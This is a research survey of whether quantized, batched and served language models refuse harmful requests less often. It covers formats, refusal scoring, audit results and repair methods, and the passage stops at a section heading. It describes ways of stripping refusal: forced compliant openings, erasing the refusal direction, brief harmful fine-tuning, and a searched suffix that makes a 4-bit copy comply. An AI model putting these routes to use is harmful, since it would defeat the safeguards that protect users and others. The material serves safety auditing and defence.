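# Where quantized, served language models become easier to exploit: weights, conversations, long contexts, caches, batches and model families

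## How a quantized model is served, and what a map of its weak points records

Large language models are programs that continue text. Chat models are trained further to answer ordinary questions and decline harmful ones. Developers usually test these refusals at full numerical precision, one prompt at a time, but people often use a different version of the model. Someone may have rounded its numbers to fit a cheaper machine, which is called quantization, and a server may compute its answers alongside those for many other users. So far, the evidence on whether such changes make a model easier to exploit differs from model to model.

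### From prompt to reply

When a user sends a question to a chat service, software on the server cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Each token becomes a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by large grids of weights, which are numbers set during training, and passes the result on.

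Each layer has an operation called attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the newest query with all earlier keys, and uses the match to decide how much of each earlier value to mix in. Old keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the server stores them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again. *Llamas on the Web* (Levine, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into prefill, where the model processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, where it produces new tokens one by one and reads the cache each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a widely used open model with 8 billion weights, needs about 128 KiB of cache per token at 16 bits, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 12 GiB, not far short of the size of the weights.

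After the last layer, the model outputs one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding appends the highest-scoring token to the text and runs the model again, until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply. Most public services instead choose at random among the more likely tokens. Researchers tend to prefer greedy decoding because it removes that source of variation. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, regenerated 100 replies from the same weights in each of two models and got identical text every time.

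The serving stack is the software, GPU code and hardware that run the model. Server programs such as vLLM group requests into batches to keep the GPU busy, and new requests join as old ones finish. Batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers, which can change the last digits of a logit.

### Rounding the weights

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest point on a coarse grid. In the simplest version, the software picks a step size *s* for a block of weights, stores the whole number *q* = round(*x*/*s*) in place of each weight *x*, and multiplies *q* by *s* when the model runs. A signed 4-bit number can hold only the sixteen whole numbers from −8 to 7.

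Suppose a block holds four weights, 0.02, −0.11, 0.40 and 1.40. The largest has to fit, so the step is 1.40/7 = 0.2. Divided by the step, the weights are 0.1, −0.55, 2 and 7, which round to 0, −1, 2 and 7. The model will therefore compute with 0, −0.2, 0.4 and 1.4. The two large weights are unchanged, but the smallest has become 0 and −0.11 has nearly doubled. The largest weight causes most of this error. Without it, the step would be about 0.057, and −0.11 would become −0.114.

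This is why practical formats use small blocks, each with its own step. It is also why the number of bits matters so much. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation that a step of Δ produces an error with a variance of about Δ²/12. Each extra bit halves the step, which cuts the variance by a factor of four.

Most people who run models on their own machines meet quantization through llama.cpp, an open-source program, and its file format GGUF. Levine and colleagues counted 177,691 compatible models on the repository Hugging Face in May 2026. Its "k-quant" formats group 256 weights into a super-block, split that into blocks of 32 with a scale each, and then round the scales too. llama.cpp's *quantize* documentation lists what the formats cost for Llama-3.1-8B:

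| Format | Bits per weight | File size (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| F16 (unquantized) | 16.00 | 14.96 |
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 7.95 |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.14 |
| Q5_K_M | 5.70 | 5.33 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.58 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.00 | 3.74 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.64 | 3.41 |
| Q2_K | 3.16 | 2.95 |

Q8_0 is from an older, simpler family, but people use it alongside the k-quants as the near-lossless option. The names are a little misleading. A "2-bit" Q2_K file uses more than 3 bits per weight on average, because the scales take up space and the software keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. The average also depends on the model. Kaya reports 5.00 bits per weight for a Q4_K_M build of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. The "4-bit" models in two studies may therefore be rather different.

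Ordinary quality holds up fairly well at these sizes. In Kurt's tests, Q3_K_S lowered the average score on five benchmarks, none of which measures refusal, from 69.5 to 65.5. The school mathematics score fell more sharply, from 77.6 to 68.3.

AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. AWQ identifies the weights that matter most, based on the size of the signals that pass through them, and scales those weights up before rounding. In the example above, doubling −0.11 gives −0.22, which rounds to −0.2. Halving the rounded value when the model runs gives −0.1, so the error drops from 0.09 to 0.01 with no change in the step. However, *AWQ* (2023) reports that larger factors eventually add error to the less important weights. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts those not yet rounded to compensate for the error already made.

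*Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how both methods try to keep each layer's output on the sample text close to the original. *GPTQ* (2022) used 128 random passages from crawled web pages as that text. The procedure does not test responses to harmful requests, so if the model still refuses them after quantization, that is a by-product of matching the original outputs.

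Large servers often use 8-bit floating point, or FP8. Here every number carries its own exponent, so the grid is fine near zero and coarse further out. *FP8-LM* (2023) describes the two usual layouts: E4M3, with four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and E5M2, which gives up one digit bit for more range. The four example weights come out like this:

| Storage | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
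|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit integers, step 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 8-bit integers, step 0.011 | 0.022 | −0.110 | 0.397 | 1.400 |
| FP8 (E4M3), no scale factor | 0.020 | −0.109 | 0.406 | 1.375 |

With FP8, the error is roughly proportional to the number, so the large value no longer makes the small ones inaccurate. *NestedFP* (2025) still found a measurable drop in accuracy compared with 16-bit models on tasks that need careful reasoning. Even so, *FP8-RL* (2026) lists three major serving programs, vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, as the main ones that use the format.

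### Rounding the cache

An operator can also quantize the KV cache, and can choose its precision separately from that of the weights. A model can have 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache, or the reverse. The weights are rounded once, before the model is served, so every request uses the same altered weights. The server rounds cache entries as it writes them during a conversation, so the error depends on the text, and in a longer conversation each new token attends to more rounded entries.

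Large values also cause problems in the KV cache. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, point out that a few positions in the key and value vectors, which they call outlier channels, vary over a much wider range than the rest. If a whole layer shares one scale, those channels set the step size for all the others. Using a separate scale for each token, each channel or each group of 64 channels reduces the distortion but requires storing more scales. The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of bits, so two experiments that both report a "4-bit cache" can have different amounts of distortion.

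### Why small errors might reach refusal

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will often answer a harmful request if it continues the text sensibly. It learns to refuse in later training, from examples of refusals and rewards for preferred replies. To measure how far into a reply this training reaches, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared a chat model with its base version on 330 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. At each position in the answer, they compared the probabilities the two models assigned to the next token. These differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

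Qi and colleagues also found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies to the harmful instructions. When they forced the base model, which had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they forced the chat models to begin with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to more than 50%. They suggest this rise occurs because training examples hardly ever show a reply that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, so the models are not trained to recover.

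These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the same paper shows that training on such recoveries extends refusal deeper into the response. But *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats refusal's concentration in the early tokens as a known property of current models.

Refusal also seems to depend on a small part of the model's internal state. Each layer passes on a vector of thousands of numbers, called its activation, and a direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports a single direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Erasing it made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

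Given later work, the fairest short description is probably that a few directions control refusal. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, confirmed for two models that one direction is enough to switch safety refusals on or off, but found several different directions that worked about equally well. For another kind of refusal, where the prompt orders the model to decline everything, even five dimensions gave incomplete control. *Minionese* (2026) reviews further studies, including one that separates a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, so a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply.

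Together, these findings suggest a plausible way for rounding to make a model easier to exploit. If the first token of a refusal has a logit of 12.31 and the first token of a compliant reply has 12.28, an error of 0.05 in either logit can reverse their order. Greedy decoding then picks the compliant token, and the model generates the rest of the reply from it.

The route is plausible, but it may not be common. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random error typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction, and it is as likely to push towards refusal as away from it. Small changes to the weights can undo refusal when someone selects them for that purpose. Qi and colleagues raised harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% with just six small updates on harmful examples. Rounding error is not selected in this way, but it is not fully random either, because it depends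 on the weights, so its effect on a particular model has to be measured.

### Attack surfaces and maps

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines an attack surface as "the set of points on the boundary of a system" where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. For a chat model, the obvious point is the text a user can send, including earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that come with it.

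As used here, an attack surface map adds measurements to this idea. Each cell represents one combination of model, precision, serving condition and attack type, and gives the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that got the model to comply. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026) is one example, built from six studies.

The attacker controls some of the map's coordinates and the operator controls others. The attacker decides what to ask, over how many turns, and how much text to put before the request. The operator decides the precision of the weights, the format of the cache and the largest permitted batch, while other users' traffic determines how full a batch is at any moment. Someone who runs the model at home controls everything but has little need for a subtle attack because, as Kaya notes, anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training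 directly.

Once an operator has settled on a setting, an attacker can try many approaches against it and keep whichever works. The highest success rate across attacks is therefore a better measure of that setting's danger than the average. But the highest of many noisy numbers is likely to be an overestimate, and each cell of the map often contains few attempts. Five models, four precisions, two cache formats, three batch sizes and four attacks already make 480 combinations. If one cell holds 50 attempts and 5 succeed, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. A surprisingly high rate should be measured again before anyone bases a policy on it.

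### Scoring a reply

Every number in a map depends on how each reply was classified, as a refusal or as compliance. The method that takes the least compute is a keyword rule, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". It misses refusals in unfamiliar wording, and it counts a reply with a cheerful opening as compliance even if nothing harmful follows. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, used two methods to score the same replies from a 4-bit model under attack. The compliance rate was 80% under the keyword rule and 46% when a language model judged the content.

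Keyword rules do even worse at detecting small changes. Banterhearts Research Lab had a person check 63 replies whose keyword label had changed between conditions, and only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. If an experiment supplies the first words of the reply, as in the forced openings above, the rule classifies the experimenter's words instead of the model's.

The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the reply and then labels the reply. Its labels can also differ from a human's. In Kaya's study, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of one model's replies, while the human annotator found it in 38.3%. Much of the gap came from replies that the length limit had cut off just as they began to comply, which the annotator counted as harmful and the judge often did not. Human labelling remains the reference, but it is slow, and in this study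 one person did all of it.

Researchers therefore report how well a judge agrees with people, or with another judge. Raw agreement flatters when one label is rare: if 95% of replies are refusals, a judge that always answers "refused" is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each party uses each label,

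κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For one of Kaya's three models, the judge and the human labels agreed on 90% of replies, but kappa was only 0.52, which implies that they would have agreed on about 79% by chance. Xu and colleagues report only slightly higher agreement between two judges, 93%, but a much higher kappa of 0.84. The lowest of these kappas is 0.104, which Banterhearts Research Lab reports between two judges in its multi-turn experiments. Absolute success rates based on either of those judges need wide margins of error. Kappa cannot show which of two labellers is right, and two judges that make the same mistakes will still have a high kappa.

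### Comparing the same prompts

Some harmful requests are easy to refuse and others are borderline, so two different sets of prompts can give different refusal rates even for the same model. The basic design in this field is therefore to send identical prompts to both versions of a model and compare the replies pair by pair. The two versions should differ in only one way, such as the precision of the weights, and should run on the same software.

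Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the comparison considerably more precise. Suppose the true compliance rate is around 20% and each version answers 500 prompts. With separate sets of prompts, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With the same prompts, if one in ten gets a different label from one version to the other, the margin is just under 3 points. Only the prompts whose labels change count in the comparison. McNemar's test, the standard one for such data, checks whether changes towards compliance outnumber changes towards refusal by more than chance would explain.

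Label flips alone are weak evidence that quantization makes a model easier to exploit. Kaya compared 8-bit copies of three small models with the 16-bit originals, starting each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. Only 7% to 35% of the replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's label changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. But the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so the overall rates moved by about one percentage point at most, which is within what chance would produce. A 4-bit result is therefore more informative when compared with the 8-bit result for the same model, which shows how often labels flip under a nearly harmless change.

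A summary measure can mislead if it counts changes in only one direction. Xu and colleagues use ConditionalFlip, the share of the original model's refusals that turn into compliance after rounding. This captures the failure that operators fear, but it omits flips from compliance to refusal, so it will be above zero even when rounding only shuffles borderline cases. In one of Kaya's 8-bit comparisons, about 4% to 5% of prompts flipped towards compliance while slightly more flipped towards refusal. A one-sided measure would have shown damage there, although the model complied no more often overall than before.

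## Fifty-one model builds: does preserved quality mean preserved refusal?

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) concludes that it is not safe to rely on a quantized model's quality scores instead of testing whether it still refuses harmful requests. People who quantize a model usually check that it still writes well and answers questions correctly. If those scores hold up, they may skip testing refusal, which also requires harmful prompts and a trustworthy judge.

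The study covers six open models from four families, each with between 1 and 8 billion weights: Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2, and Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B. Each model comes in several builds, meaning versions at different precisions. Forty builds are GGUF files at seven precision levels, from 16-bit down to Q2_K, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ versions. The baseline is the 16-bit build for four of the models, and Q8_0 for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no 16-bit build. Excluding the six baselines leaves 45 builds to compare with them.

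Kadadekar measured quality on 735 prompts per build, including summaries, questions, code and creative writing. BERTScore measures how close the model's answer is in meaning to a reference answer. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and a third score rates coherence. Another 468 prompts measured safety, including plainly harmful requests from the AdvBench set, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a refusal), and questions about facts and social stereotypes. The published changes in refusal are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests that 220 of these prompts concerned refusal. With 220 prompts, chance alone can move the refusal rate by about 4 points if a harmless change flips one label in ten.

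### Builds that write well but refuse less

Kadadekar's main category is the "hidden-danger" build, in which quality stays within 2 points of the baseline while refusal falls by at least 10. In practice the quality limit applies only to losses. A build whose quality score rises by 8 points can also count, since a quality check would approve it. A "near-hidden-danger" build may lose up to 5 points of quality.

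Nine builds meet the first definition and one meets the second. The table adds a column from Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), an earlier analysis of the same 51 builds that measured refusal with both a keyword rule and a judge. All figures are percentage-point changes from the baseline.

| Build | BERTScore | Refusal (keyword rule) | Refusal (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −44.29 |
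| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −37.44 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 | −28.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 | −21.82 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −3.64 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 | −3.64 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K (near) | −2.12 | −11.36 | −8.43 |

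Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are in the hidden-danger class, compared with two of the 40 GGUF files. Two other builds, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost 25 and 48 points of refusal, but their BERTScore also fell by about 13 points, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. In the milder GGUF formats, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, the refusal rate measured by the judge never changed by more than 2.73 points in any model.

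The last column matters because the class depends on keywords. Under the judge, the three GGUF builds in the table each lose less than 10 points, so none would qualify. The keyword rule works particularly poorly for Mistral-7B, which tends to decline in phrases the rule does not list. Its GGUF builds refused 12% to 29% of harmful requests by keyword, compared with 83% to 93% according to the judge.

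Llama-3.2-3B at Q4_K_M, a popular build, just meets Kadadekar's stated definition. Its refusal rate by keyword fell 10.00 points while its BERTScore fell by 0.89. The paper leaves it out, which was probably right, since the build's refusal rate was 100% by the judge's scoring and 66.4% by keyword.

Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.873. The paper reports that none of the ten builds changed class, which is hard to reconcile with the first judge's figures for the three GGUF builds. The five large drops among the Llama and Phi builds are much more reliable, since each is above 20 points under both the keyword rule and the first judge.

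### A change of software

These five builds have a different problem. Banterhearts ran the GGUF files in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the AWQ and GPTQ builds in the Transformers library. The baseline for both groups was a GGUF file, so the comparison for the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds changes both the quantization method and the software.

The quality scores give some reason to suspect the software. Llama-3.2-1B gained 27 points of ROUGE-L under GPTQ and 26 under AWQ, and rounding is unlikely to improve a small model's writing that much. The two programs may format the prompt or end the reply differently, which could change both the text and the refusals. But Kadadekar's final safety check did not reject two of the 11 builds after the same switch, so the switch does not harm every model.

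Comparing each AWQ or GPTQ build with the unrounded model, both run in Transformers, would settle this. Kadadekar loaded the 16-bit originals in Transformers to study their internal states, but the results for the 51 builds include no refusal rates from those runs.

Kaya kept the software the same and got a very different result for one of these models. On jailbreak prompts, Llama-3.2-3B complied 1.0 point more often after AWQ, which could be due to chance, and 5.2 points less often after GPTQ. Kaya's prompts and build tools also differed from Kadadekar's, so these results don't refute the 21- to 23-point losses, but they make it risky to attribute those losses to AWQ and GPTQ in general.

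The cause may matter less to someone choosing what to deploy. A team that moves from a GGUF file to an AWQ build will often change software too, and its users will experience the combined effect. Kadadekar's advice to run both quality and safety tests, rather than treating quality results as a substitute for safety tests, applies whatever the cause.

### Thirty-six correlations

Kadadekar also tested whether refusal reliably falls when quality falls. If it did, a quality score could serve as a warning even if it missed a few builds. For each model, Kadadekar correlated three quality measures with six safety measures (refusal, truthfulness and bias, each scored by keywords and by a judge) across that model's builds, using both raw scores and changes from baseline. In all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive for at least one model and negative for at least one other.

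This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If quality and safety were unrelated and each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six models would have the same sign only once in 32 times, so about 35 of the 36 pairings would have mixed signs anyway. The result does count against a strong relationship that holds for every model. But it doesn't show whether the relationship truly differs between models or the signs vary by chance, and most of the individual correlations rest on only five to eight builds.

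A few of the correlations are strong enough to be informative. Banterhearts reports a correlation of −0.92 between coherence and refusal in Llama-3.2-3B, and +0.77 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The most heavily rounded Qwen builds became less coherent and refused less often. Heavy rounding also made the Llama model less coherent, but its refusal rate, measured by keyword, rose 18.64 points at Q3_K_S and 16.36 at Q2_K. A quality check would flag the heavily rounded builds of both models, but only the Qwen builds had become easier to exploit.

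Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, can likewise fail to warn of refusal loss. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that it also misses this loss when the cache is rounded.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

In builds that refuse less, the remaining refusals also tend to look different. They open in more varied ways and run longer. Kadadekar turned this into a screen, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which uses four features of a build's refusals:

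- the share that begin with the model's most common opening
- the proportion of openings that are distinct
- the entropy of the openings, a measure of how evenly the refusals spread across them
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature, Kadadekar takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it so that the smallest change in the study becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. With φ₁ to φ₄ as the rescaled changes, the index is a weighted sum:

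RTSI = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *w*₃φ₃ + *w*₄φ₄.

Each feature's weight is proportional to the strength of its correlation with the loss of refusal. The strongest correlation is −0.78, for the proportion of distinct openings. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ scores 0.43, which is high risk. The share of its most common opening fell by 33.5 points, the proportion of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

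The screen classified 23 of the 45 builds as low-risk and sent the other 22 for direct safety testing. Those 22 included all ten dangerous builds. The best single feature, the proportion of distinct openings, caught nine of the ten when it also classified 23 builds as low-risk.

But Kadadekar chose the features, weights, scales and cutoffs with these same builds in view, so catching all ten shows that the screen fits the data but is much weaker evidence that it predicts well. A partial check left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scales from the other 44, and scored the missing build. The result did not change, but the features and cutoffs stayed fixed, and other builds of the same model remained in the sample. Even taken at face value, ten catches out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Kadadekar found no suitable public data for testing the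 index and recommends recalibrating it before using it on other software.

Testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build would have worked about as well as using RTSI. All ten dangerous builds are in those four formats, so this much simpler rule would have caught them all and left 22 builds untested, one fewer than RTSI, without any analysis of refusals. The rule also benefits from hindsight, but it shows that the index adds little on this sample. Computing RTSI also requires collecting the model's replies to harmful prompts, and a judge could score those replies directly.

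Kadadekar had hoped that the model's internal state might give a signal that took less work to obtain, and examined 17 builds: the 16-bit originals and the AWQ and GPTQ versions. Neither the uncertainty of the first token nor changes in the model's confidence in its answers separated dangerous builds from the others. The refusal direction barely turned in any quantized build, and its cosine similarity with the original direction stayed above 0.97, where 1 means no turn. Refusal could still fall a lot, because the model's activations can move less far along a nearly unchanged direction, and cosine similarity does not measure that distance.

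The fourth probe did find a difference in rounding error. Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer examined that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons took on 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in safe and dangerous builds, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

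### Broken replies that count as compliance

When rounding damages a model so badly that its replies stop making sense, the results of a refusal test can be seriously misleading. Agnihotri and colleagues provide the clearest example. They use the term "jagged robustness" for the uneven way abilities and safeguards survive quantization. They tested two sizes of one model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. A judge decided whether each reply fulfilled the request. BF16 is the 16-bit original, and INT4 is plain rounding to 4-bit integers.

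| Format | Qwen3-4B: requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: requests fulfilled | Qwen3-1.7B: incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 14.67% | 56.67% | 3.11% |
| INT8 | 13.33% | 59.78% | 3.78% |
| AWQ | 11.00% | 60.22% | 7.55% |
| INT4 | 19.00% | 77.56% | 42.00% |

In the larger model, AWQ lowered harmful compliance by 3.67 percentage points and INT4 raised it by 4.33. With 300 prompts, these are differences of 11 and 13 replies, and Agnihotri and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so neither is clearly distinguishable from chance. The INT4 build changed more on DeceptionBench, where the prompts invite the model to deceive someone. It complied 53.67% of the time, up from 42.67%. It followed ordinary, clearly stated instructions almost as well as before (82.33% against 83.33%), so a check of instruction-following alone would have missed the change.

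The smaller model's rise at INT4 was far larger, at 20.89 points, but 42% of its INT4 replies were incoherent. Agnihotri and colleagues marked a reply as incoherent if more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats. In one incoherent reply, the user had asked for an insult, and the model kept repeating itself about not "insinuating" anyone.

An attacker gains nothing from a reply like that, but a keyword rule counts it as compliance because it has no refusal phrase. A judge may do the same if its only choices are "fulfilled" and "not fulfilled", because the text stays near the topic and contains no refusal.

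At INT4, the shares of fulfilled and incoherent replies add up to 119.56%, so at least 19.56% of all replies were both. Coherent compliance was therefore at most 58%. It was at least 53.6% in the original model, so it could have risen by at most about 4.4 points. Some of the repetitive replies may have contained harmful material before they began to loop, but the model's reduced ability to write coherently probably explains most of the apparent loss of safety. Its score for writing working code also fell, from 41.46% to 9.15%.

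*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports an extreme case in which Gemma-7B gave only invalid or irrelevant replies after SmoothQuant, a method that rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits. Two automatic classifiers scored its attack success rate at 100%, up from 5.4% and 9.3%. The researchers recognised the problem and dropped this combination from the rest of their analysis.

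Incoherent replies can also make a model look safer than it is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at the most random sampling setting it tested, and suggests that the replies there may have been too muddled to engage with the request. Whether an incoherent reply raises or lowers the measured danger depends on its label. Kaya avoids much of this problem by giving the judge a separate "incoherent" label and leaving those replies out of the harmful count.

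Agnihotri and colleagues then tested whether an attacker could exploit the gap between a model and its 4-bit copy. They searched for a single piece of text to add to requests so that the original Qwen3-4B would refuse them and the INT4 build would comply. On 426 requests not used in the search, the text widened the gap in compliance between the two models from 8.2 to 13.6 points, according to their judge. More than half of that increase came from the original model refusing more often, while INT4 compliance rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%. These rates are much higher than those in the table above, partly because this experiment used a different judge.

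### Audits that disagree

Studies of this question disagree even on the direction of the effect. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families, with about 322,000 replies and six judge models. Four-bit AWQ left attack success unchanged or lowered it in seven of the nine. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the weakest of the nine before quantization, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. In Kadadekar's study, by contrast, AWQ was one of the two most dangerous formats.

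*MOMAT* (2026) reports that quantization to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations raised attack success on two prompt sets by 4.4 and 3.0 points in a 7B model, but lowered it by 0.7 and 2.0 points in a 13B model. The paper attributes the difference to larger models having more redundancy to absorb the error. That is reasonable, but one model of each size cannot establish it, and changes this small may be partly noise.

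Al Hakim and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion weights with five quantization methods. Excluding the broken Gemma build, they found small, mixed changes on harmful prompts in English. On HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions, AWQ lowered attack success by 0.67 points in two models and raised it by 1.33 points in the third, a difference of two to four replies per model. GPTQ cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of English multiple-choice safety questions, from 76.5% to 34.7%, but the same build's attack success on HEx-PHI rose by only 1.33 points. Safe replies to harmful prompts declined more, and more consistently, in other languages. With GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies fell from 15.2% to 6.9% in Korean and from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic, compared with a drop of 4.6 points in English. Audits that use only English prompts, as most do, could therefore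 miss much of the damage.

Kaya found clear changes in opposite directions in the same study. When given the start of a compliant reply, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original model. When given jailbreak prompts without a supplied opening, Llama-3.2-3B complied 10.3 points less often. The effect also does not always grow as precision falls. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes earlier findings that compression can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, which is consistent with Llama-3.2-3B's results at the two lowest precisions Kadadekar tested.

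*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) shows Qwen2.5-1.5B refusing to write a phishing message at 16 bits and writing it at 4 bits. Single examples like this can't settle the question. Even 8-bit copies flip several percent of labels in both directions, so almost any pair of builds will produce a few such examples and others that point the opposite way.

The audits differ in their models, prompts, judges and software, and any of these could account for part of the disagreement. Kaya suggests another reason, which is that each build has its own rounding error, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Across the studies, the biggest losses mostly occur in small models or in models that were already weak at refusing. None of the studies covers the largest models. Kadadekar's biggest model has under 8 billion weights, and MOMAT's has 13 billion.

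### Protecting refusal during quantization

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that matching the original model's outputs on ordinary text is not enough for a deployed model. It adds a step before quantization that aims to preserve alignment as well, and reports the best safety results among the methods it compared when both weights and activations are at 4 bits.

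Al Hakim and colleagues instead leave the most important weights unrounded. Their method, Critical Weight Protection, estimates how much each weight matters for safety by measuring how sharply the model's error on a set of safety examples would change if that weight changed. Technically, this is the average squared gradient over 128 examples. They calculate the same quantity for ordinary instructions and subtract it:

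safety score = sensitivity on safety examples − β × sensitivity on ordinary examples.

The constant β, usually 1, sets how strongly the method discounts weights that are important in general. The method calculates a matching score for fairness and adds the two scores together. The highest-scoring 60% of weights stay at 16 bits, and AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

In Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on HEx-PHI was 9.67% for the original, 9.00% with ordinary AWQ and 7.33% with protection. In Qwen2.5-7B, where AWQ had done slight damage, the figures were 12.67%, 14.00% and 10.00%. Protection also produced large gains in other languages. Llama's share of safe replies in Korean was 15.2% for the original, 9.6% with AWQ and 66.1% with protection. In Arabic, the figures were 31.9%, 24.7% and 89.1%.

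Leaving weights unrounded should at best restore the original model's behaviour, so it cannot by itself explain the last result, a model 50 points safer than the original. The mixture of rounded and unrounded weights may have made this model refuse more in general. The researchers found no loss of usefulness on ordinary instructions, but that test may contain few harmless requests that look dangerous. In Kaya's study, the Llama build that complied with fewer jailbreaks also refused harmless prompts written in the same style 5.7 points more often.

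Protection also uses up most of the memory quantization would save. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits per weight, before scale factors. A Q8_0 file uses 8.5 bits per weight, and in Kadadekar's tests, quantizing to Q8_0 never changed the judge's refusal rate by more than 2.6 points. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits, about the same as Q6_K. That version still lowered HEx-PHI attack success to 6.67%, but it reduced SafetyBench accuracy by 2.7 points.

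It is also unclear which weights are most important to protect. *Q-resafe* (2025), an earlier repair method, ranks them with a different sensitivity score. Al Hakim and colleagues tried that ranking within their own procedure, protecting 20% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with their own ranking, it led to a lower attack success rate on one set of harmful prompts (3.44% against 4.79%) but a higher one on HEx-PHI (9.33% against 6.67%).

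Other repairs are for fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal even before quantization. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, proposes projecting the quantized weights back into a subspace associated with safe behaviour. *Q-realign* (2026) makes the repair during quantization, adjusting each layer's rounding settings until the model's internal states again separate harmful from harmless requests. It restored the safety of a fine-tuned 7B model in 40 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

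## Is 4-bit rounding different from random noise of the same size?

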